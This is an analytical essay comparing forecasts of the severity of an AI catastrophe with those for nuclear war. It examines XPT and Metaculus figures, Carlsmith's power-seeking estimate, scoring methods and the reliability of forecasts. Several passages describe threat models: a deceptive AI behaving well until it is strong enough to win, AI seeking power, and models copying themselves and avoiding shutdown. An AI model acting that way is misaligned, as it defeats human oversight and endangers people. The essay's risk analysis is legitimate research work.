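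An AI could pass the threshold through access to powerful weapons as well as through intelligence. Even a fairly simple program could pass it if a government had connected it to nuclear missiles. In *Conditional Trees*, superforecasters gave an 18% chance that AI would become involved in nuclear weapons by 2030. This would count as having happened if, for example, an official of a nuclear power said that it had put AI into its launch system or planned to. They also gave a 39% chance that by 2030 a panel of experts would think an extinction-level pathogen could be made within 70 years, probably for under $5 million. The more often weak AI has access to such weapons, the less we can infer about an AI's intelligence from the size of the disaster it causes.

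### Whether smaller disasters would come first

If AI becomes dangerous gradually, a system that can kill thousands should appear before one that can kill billions. People would see the damage and respond, perhaps with tighter controls or a halt to development. In Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, 135 forecasters gave a median probability of 75% that a malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

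This argument assumes that the danger grows in small steps. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* describes a long-standing fear among people who work on AI safety that AI would go suddenly from harmless to able to cause extinction, leaving no time to learn from smaller failures. Its author has nevertheless become more optimistic that people could identify a misaligned AI and stop it.

*Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests that strict rules might prevent any notable incident until AI was capable enough to get around them, at which point it could probably cause a large disaster. Its author instead expects incidents to become gradually more severe, because no such rules were in place and models would leak or fall into careless hands. A deceptive AI might also cause no notable incidents at first if it behaved well until it was strong enough to win.

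People might respond badly even after a warning. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about an event in which AI kills more than a million people without anyone intending it, and experts then judge that the world's response has barely reduced the risk of another. The seven who answered gave this a 6% chance by 2050. If it happened, it would multiply their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 23 on average, though one person's strong opinion accounts for much of that. In a later survey, the average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.94% to 6.2% if the disaster happened and experts also considered extinction-level pathogens feasible.

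These forecasters were sceptical about AI risk, which makes their concern about a bad response notable. But a million deaths is only 1/800 of the number that would count as a global catastrophe. The question also combined the disaster with a weak response, so the answers don't show what the forecasters would think after a disaster that led to effective action.

A successful response to a warning would make the world safer by reducing the number of catastrophes, but it could raise or lower their severity. Suppose that, without a warning, 10 in 1,000 futures would contain a milder AI catastrophe and another 10 a near-extinction. Half the catastrophes would then be near-extinctions, a severity of 50%. If the response stopped clumsy systems from causing eight of the milder catastrophes but prevented only two of the near-extinctions, severity would rise to 80%. If it instead stopped people from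 building the most capable systems, and so prevented eight near-extinctions and two milder catastrophes, severity would fall to 20%.

### Carlsmith's trillion-dollar failure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the question in another way in a 2022 report on AI systems that seek power. Hadshar gives the first four steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened. All of them concern the period up to 2070:

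- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that has advanced abilities, can plan and understands its strategic situation
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems
- 40% that it is much harder to build versions that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but still look attractive to use
- 65% that some deployed systems do seek power in ways that cause very great harm, such as more than $1 trillion in damage

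Multiplying these gives the chance of a failure on that scale:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135, or about 14%

Carlsmith's overall estimate for an existential catastrophe was 5%. The chance that a trillion-dollar failure leads on to permanent disempowerment, and that this destroys humanity's long-term potential, must therefore be:

0.05 / 0.135 = 0.37, or 37%

This is close to the latest Metaculus median, but it measures the chance of losing control given a certain financial loss, not the severity of a catastrophe in deaths. A failure could cost $1 trillion without killing anyone, and humanity could lose control permanently with its population intact. One commenter on *Probability of AI-caused disaster* pointed out that the sudden popularity of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had an effect of about $1 trillion on the technology sector. Carlsmith would not count that, because no AI was seeking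 power, but it shows that a trillion-dollar loss can happen without anything close to 800 million deaths.

Turning Carlsmith's 37% into a severity requires more assumptions. Of 100 failures that each cause a trillion dollars in damage, 37 would permanently disempower humanity. Suppose that 15 of those 37 kill nearly everyone and five more kill at least a tenth of humanity, and that ten of the other 63 also kill at least a tenth before people bring them under control. Then 15 of the 30 catastrophes kill nearly everyone, a severity of 50%. If only three of the 37 killed nearly everyone and the other numbers stayed the same, the severity would be 17%. Both severities are consistent with Carlsmith's estimate.

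Carlsmith's calculation also covers only AI that seeks power in unintended ways, not misuse or simple accidents. Hadshar lists the 14% alongside the XPT's forecasts of AI catastrophes, but the XPT question covered more causes and required far more deaths.

### Losing control with or without a catastrophe

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki described three permanent outcomes that AI could lead to. One is extinction. Another is irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the ability to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, which could happen even in a rich and healthy society. They gave no probabilities, and they treated the ability to prevent a catastrophe separately from the ability to avoid a permanent outcome once a catastrophe has begun.

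Near-extinction differs from all three outcomes. If an AI killed 96% of people and then broke down, and the survivors rebuilt, that would be a near-extinction without a permanent outcome. An AI that killed 20% and ruled the rest forever would cause a permanent outcome without coming close to extinction. So the chance that an AI catastrophe has a permanent outcome could be higher or lower than its conditional severity. The three outcomes can also overlap, so adding their probabilities could count some futures twice.

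Sienicki and Sienicki also describe the gradual route to disempowerment, which involves no catastrophe. Handing over decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they might keep the right to overrule the AI or the means to replace it. If they did permanently lose control this way, the loss would not be counted in either half of the severity calculation. The conditional severity for AI could therefore be high even if this were the most likely bad outcome.

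Forecasting questions tend to leave out futures in which people survive but lose control, partly because it is much harder to decide whether people are still in charge than to count survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a project in which people worried about AI and sceptics tried to find the source of their disagreement. A team member, writing as Jhrosenberg in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, said the group had struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia".

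In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the forecasts depended heavily on which outcomes were counted. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. For a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The longer period must explain part of the narrower gap, but many sceptics evidently thought AI could do lasting harm without killing everyone this century.

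Smaller losses of control are easier to define. *Conditional Trees* included a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something such as freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for a year or keep 5% of its voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Superforecasters gave this a 16% chance. The worried experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 17% on average, and they would nearly double that estimate if such an event happened, even though it would not have to kill anyone.

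## How far such forecasts can be trusted

Even if forecasters agreed on which events count as AI catastrophes, their forecasts could still be inaccurate. Nobody can yet check a forecast of near-extinction, and when researchers changed how they asked the public the question, the typical answer fell by a factor of more than half a million. But AI would still rank highest if an error inflated the figures for every hazard equally, so it matters which hazards each problem affects.

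### The missing reward for accuracy

Forecasting tournaments encourage honesty by penalising inaccurate forecasts. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but reports *q* can expect a penalty of:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But after a near-extinction, there would probably be no tournament left to impose the penalty in the first half of the formula. That leaves only the second half, which is smallest when *q* is zero, so a person who cared only about their score would always answer 0%.

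Conditional questions also give forecasters a reason to answer too low. The questions are void if no catastrophe occurs, and forecasters would be scored only after a catastrophe that left many survivors, when the lowest answer would score best. Someone who believed the chance was 50% would gain more by answering 0% than someone who believed it was 5%. This incentive should therefore lower the figure for AI more than the figure for nuclear war, so it can't explain why the figure for AI is higher.

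Probably few forecasters lower their answers on purpose, since hardly anyone answering a Metaculus question about 2100 can expect to be alive then and still care about points. They therefore also have little to gain from spending a week on research instead of a minute. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and short-run events that can stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

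### Reciprocal scoring

For dates after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring instead of scoring forecasts against outcomes. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Those whose predictions came closest to the groups' actual forecasts got the best scores, so they could be scored without waiting until 2100.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other people's answers. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the best guess about those answers should be the most accurate answer, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions with known outcomes, randomly assigning some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better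 than a control group.

People can also converge on a number just because it is well known. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described some XPT debates in which experts cited Toby Ord's published estimates and superforecasters replied that these were just one philosopher's opinion. A participant who expected many experts to follow Ord could have scored well by predicting Ord's number, whether or not it was right.

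Participants with the best reciprocal scores expected an AI catastrophe to be much less severe than the other participants did. The table uses figures from Hadshar to compare the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| Forecasters | People | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 | Conditional severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Top-scoring superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |
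| All AI experts | 29 or 30 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Top-scoring AI experts | 5 | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |

The top superforecasters thought a catastrophe almost as likely as the other superforecasters did, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was less than a quarter of the whole group's. If the top superforecasters are the better judges, the usual figures for AI are several times too high.

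The institute doubts that the scores show this. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this extends to forecasts for 2100. Superforecasters got higher scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may only reflect familiarity with how other superforecasters think.

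People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert with low estimates would more easily guess the superforecasters' answers. That could explain the pattern among the experts, but not why the best superforecasters gave extinction estimates so far below their own group's median.

The expert figure is also very noisy because it comes from five people, so each median is one person's answer. Their medians imply a severity of 16% for the period to 2050 but 8% for the period to 2100, whereas the severity for AI experts as a whole rises slightly, from 22% to 25%.

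Even the lower AI estimates are higher than those for nuclear war. The 5% is more than twice the 1.9% that all superforecasters gave nuclear war, although the 8% is only slightly above the nuclear experts' 6.9%. A fair comparison would use the same top scorers' estimates for nuclear war. Those may also have been lower than average, since people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risk estimates overall.

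### Dividing one median by another

The XPT's severity figures, each one median divided by another, may be numbers that none of the participants believed. Here is an invented example with three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own conditional severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| B | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| C | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Median | 2% | 0.5% | 50% |

Dividing the medians gives 0.5 / 2 = 25%, but the median of the three forecasters' own severities is 50%. Dividing the averages instead gives 0.53 / 4.33, or about 12%, which is the right answer for someone who gives each forecaster's probabilities equal weight. Forecaster A then has the most influence, because A gives the highest probability of a catastrophe.

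The error can also go the other way. Suppose the three pairs of estimates for catastrophe and extinction were 20% and 1%, 2% and 0.1%, and 2% and 1%. The medians would give a severity of 50%, while two of the three people's estimates would each imply 5%. The only certain limit is that the ratio of medians can't exceed 100%, as long as nobody thinks extinction is more likely than a catastrophe.

This problem matters because the XPT participants' answers were extremely far apart. Leaving out people who answered zero, the 95th percentile estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 37%, and the 5th percentile estimate was about one in a million. The equivalent figures for nuclear war were about 4% and seven in a million. Among superforecasters alone, the highest estimate for AI was about 100 billion times the lowest. Seven of the 163 people who answered the AI question gave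 exactly zero, as did ten of the 161 who answered the nuclear war question.

The institute used medians because extreme answers have little effect on them. But the forecasters disagreed so much that those near the median for a catastrophe may not be the same people as those near the median for extinction. The XPT's 18% and 25% for AI should therefore be read as rough summaries of two separate sets of answers.

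The direct answers on Metaculus avoid this problem, but different people answer each question, so the gap between the medians for AI and nuclear war partly reflects who answered. At one point, the unweighted forecasts in the Ragnarök series implied about a 12% chance of near-extinction by 2100, while forecasters on a separate Metaculus question put the chance of human extinction by then at 0.3%. Both can be right only if about one in 40 near-extinctions would lead to extinction by 2100.

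### Very small probabilities

Most people have little experience telling a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance. As an example, Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to be an optimist when asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and answered about 15%.

The institute tested how much the form of a question affects people's forecasts. It first asked several hundred members of the public for percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. It then showed the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities, and asked for odds instead. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. The AI estimate was now 600,000 times smaller, although nobody had presented a new argument about AI.

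The second set of answers may be no better than the first. When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low. In either case, they had no precise probability in mind.

Knowing the odds of one rare event can sometimes help people estimate the odds of another. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, how likely someone in the United States was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Researchers can run many tests like this because the true rates are known, but they can't do the same for extinction. If extinction never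 happens, nobody learns whether one in a billion was a better forecast than 1%.

The public's answers are weak evidence that comparisons between hazards are more reliable than the absolute estimates. AI's share of the total extinction risk was 40% in the first format and 50% in the second, so it changed little even though the estimates of both AI risk and total risk fell sharply. The evidence is weak because people who chose the lowest available number for every hazard were not comparing them.

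A new format could still change conditional severity (the ratio of the extinction estimate to the catastrophe estimate) a lot, because extinction is less likely than a catastrophe and people may exaggerate its chance more. The ratio would stay the same if the format cut both estimates by the same factor. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect" that could cause the greater exaggeration. Someone whose best guess is 1% can easily err upwards to 5% but can't go below zero, so errors near the bottom of the scale tend to push estimates up.

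Such an effect would probably exaggerate nuclear war's severity proportionally more than AI's, because the superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear war, 0.074%, is closer to zero than their 0.38% for AI. If both medians are too high for this reason, the proportional gap between the two hazards is probably wider than it looks.

As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or domain experts. Both groups should be less easily swayed than the public, since superforecasters practise using probabilities and many experts had already thought about these risks. But even if the effect on them were a thousand times weaker than on the public, it would change a forecast by a factor of 600.

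### Who the forecasters are

There is no standard qualification for an expert on AI catastrophes. People who build AI systems know how they work, but the severity of a catastrophe also depends on how pathogens spread, how robots are made and how isolated communities get food, which they may know little about. The XPT's figure for AI experts comes from about 30 people. All but two of their estimates for extinction by 2100 were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between about one in a thousand and near certainty. In a group this small and divided, replacing a few members could change the median a lot.

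The experts who took part were also unusual. The tournament took months, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been especially interested in unlikely disasters. But Karger points out that the most worried experts may have stayed away because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong to see these risks as serious, so the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

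People who gave a high estimate for one hazard also tended to give high estimates for others. Karger suggests that they may think the world is more fragile, or expect governments to respond less well to a crisis, than other people do. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the estimates, but the effect of such general views should partly cancel out when the same person compares two hazards.

The superforecasters' comparison of AI with nuclear war is more reliable than the domain experts' because largely the same superforecasters answered both questions, while the experts' 25% for AI and 6.9% for nuclear war come from different specialists. If people who study AI are more pessimistic in general than people who study nuclear weapons, part of the gap between those two figures reflects that pessimism rather than the hazards.

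More discussion seems unlikely to settle the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. During the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. But the gap remained wide, and Karger isn't sure that persuasion caused the declines.

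The institute's later project with 22 participants, some worried about AI and others sceptical, had much the same result. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but they hardly changed their forecasts. The two sides started about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected that learning the answer to even the most informative question that could be settled by 2030 would narrow the gap by only about one point.

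### The record on questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

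The typical participant was nevertheless less accurate than two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That gave weak evidence that the median was better than assuming no change, but no evidence that it was better than extending the trend. The simple methods did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. They would not help forecast a catastrophe that has never happened.

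Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The institute compared their forecasts with the results AI systems achieved on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given these results a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and superforecasters 2.3%. General caution about technology alone does not explain these errors, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than there was by 2024.

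These errors are a reason to expect that the higher severity the superforecasters forecast for AI late in the century will apply sooner. The superforecasters made no comparable mistake about nuclear weapons that would raise the nuclear figure too, so there is some reason to widen the gap between AI and nuclear war. However, skill at mathematics and language tests is only part of what an AI would need to kill people on a large scale.

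The results don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a similar finding for biology. Participants predicted the results of a controlled trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work, and estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of participants put that chance at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, but those who predicted the trial more accurately gave much the same estimates as the others.

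Many more of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Even if one group did clearly better on questions like this, that would be better evidence about how soon powerful AI arrives than about how many people an AI catastrophe would kill.

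### The objection that nobody can test the claim

Heidy Khlaaf's objection that scientific claims must be falsifiable applies to the severity figures as well as to claims that AI could kill people in unknown ways. The CNN report carried by Scripps News contrasts predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's plan to send people to Mars. Anyone can ask whether Musk's company has a working vehicle or a lander, but people who predict extinction often give few details to check. Eric Xing accepts vague appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence in casual conversation, but thinks legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

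Khlaaf is right that no result in the next few years could refute a severity estimate of 30%. Meteorologists can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance, but nobody has a set of AI catastrophes in which to count how many ended in near-extinction. An estimate of 1% can't be tested either, nor can the 5% for nuclear war, because no war has ever killed a tenth of humanity. If untestable estimates are worthless, we can't say whether an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war would be more severe.

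Forecasts about nuclear war have an advantage over those about AI because scientists can test more of the steps that lead to the death toll, such as how soot behaves in the atmosphere. Some steps in the argument about AI are testable too. The institute's sceptics said they would raise their estimate of extinction from AI from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such evidence would make the mechanism more believable, but it could not show whether the severity was 30% or 60%.

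Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the objection further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They describe these probabilities as speculation presented as measurement. They accept that evidence of an existential risk might come too late to act on, but point out that governments have to set priorities and, for example, don't worry much about an alien invasion.

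*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends forecasts as a way of holding people to account, because others can see who keeps making accurate predictions about AI. This argument works for predictions about the next few years, but it is much less convincing for predictions of how severe a catastrophe would be, because accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions was almost unrelated to views about long-run risks.

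Anyone who has to choose between hazards needs some estimate of their probabilities. A foundation that can pay for either pandemic preparation or AI safety must divide its money, and if it doesn't write down probabilities, it will rely on unstated ones. Karger recommends testing the decision with both groups' forecasts. If a policy looks worthwhile whether the chance of extinction from AI is 0.3% or 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter for that policy. If it looks worthwhile at only one of those figures, the policymaker should be uncertain about it.

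In surveys, the XPT's organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the hazards. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though their forecasts for extinction from AI were very different. They agreed less about how to spend $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet working on any of the hazards. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI.

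A foundation choosing between hazards has a reason to make estimates, but that doesn't make the estimates accurate. It could reasonably use the forecasts to decide which hazards to examine more closely, without letting its whole budget depend on whether AI's severity is 18% or 55%.

### Errors in the size and errors in the ranking

The ranking would reverse only if an error affected AI and nuclear war very differently. The superforecasters' medians would have to exaggerate AI's severity about ten times as much as nuclear war's. The factor is six for the latest Metaculus medians and 3.6 for the XPT's domain experts.

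The lack of a reward for accuracy, the difficulty of estimating small probabilities and a generally gloomy view of the world apply to both hazards, so they cast doubt mainly on the size of the figures and less on the ratio between them. If the superforecasters were right about the chance of a catastrophe but gave every kind of extinction 100 times too high a probability, AI's severity would be 0.18% and nuclear war's 0.019%. Extinction would be very unlikely after either catastrophe, but AI would still be about ten times as severe.

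Problems that affect the estimate for one hazard more than the other cast more doubt on the ranking. They include comparing AI specialists' forecasts with nuclear specialists' forecasts, comparing different groups of forecasters on Metaculus, and using a rule for assigning causes that leaves milder disasters out of AI's total. Dividing medians is another, because it can distort the figure for AI in one direction and the figure for nuclear war in the other. None of these alone clearly explains a tenfold gap, but a few together could explain the much smaller gap between the domain experts' figures.

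The XPT's individual forecasts are public, so anyone could calculate each participant's own severity for AI and for nuclear war, then count how many rated AI higher. If most of the superforecasters did, the ranking would no longer depend on ratios of medians, although it would still depend on their judgement.
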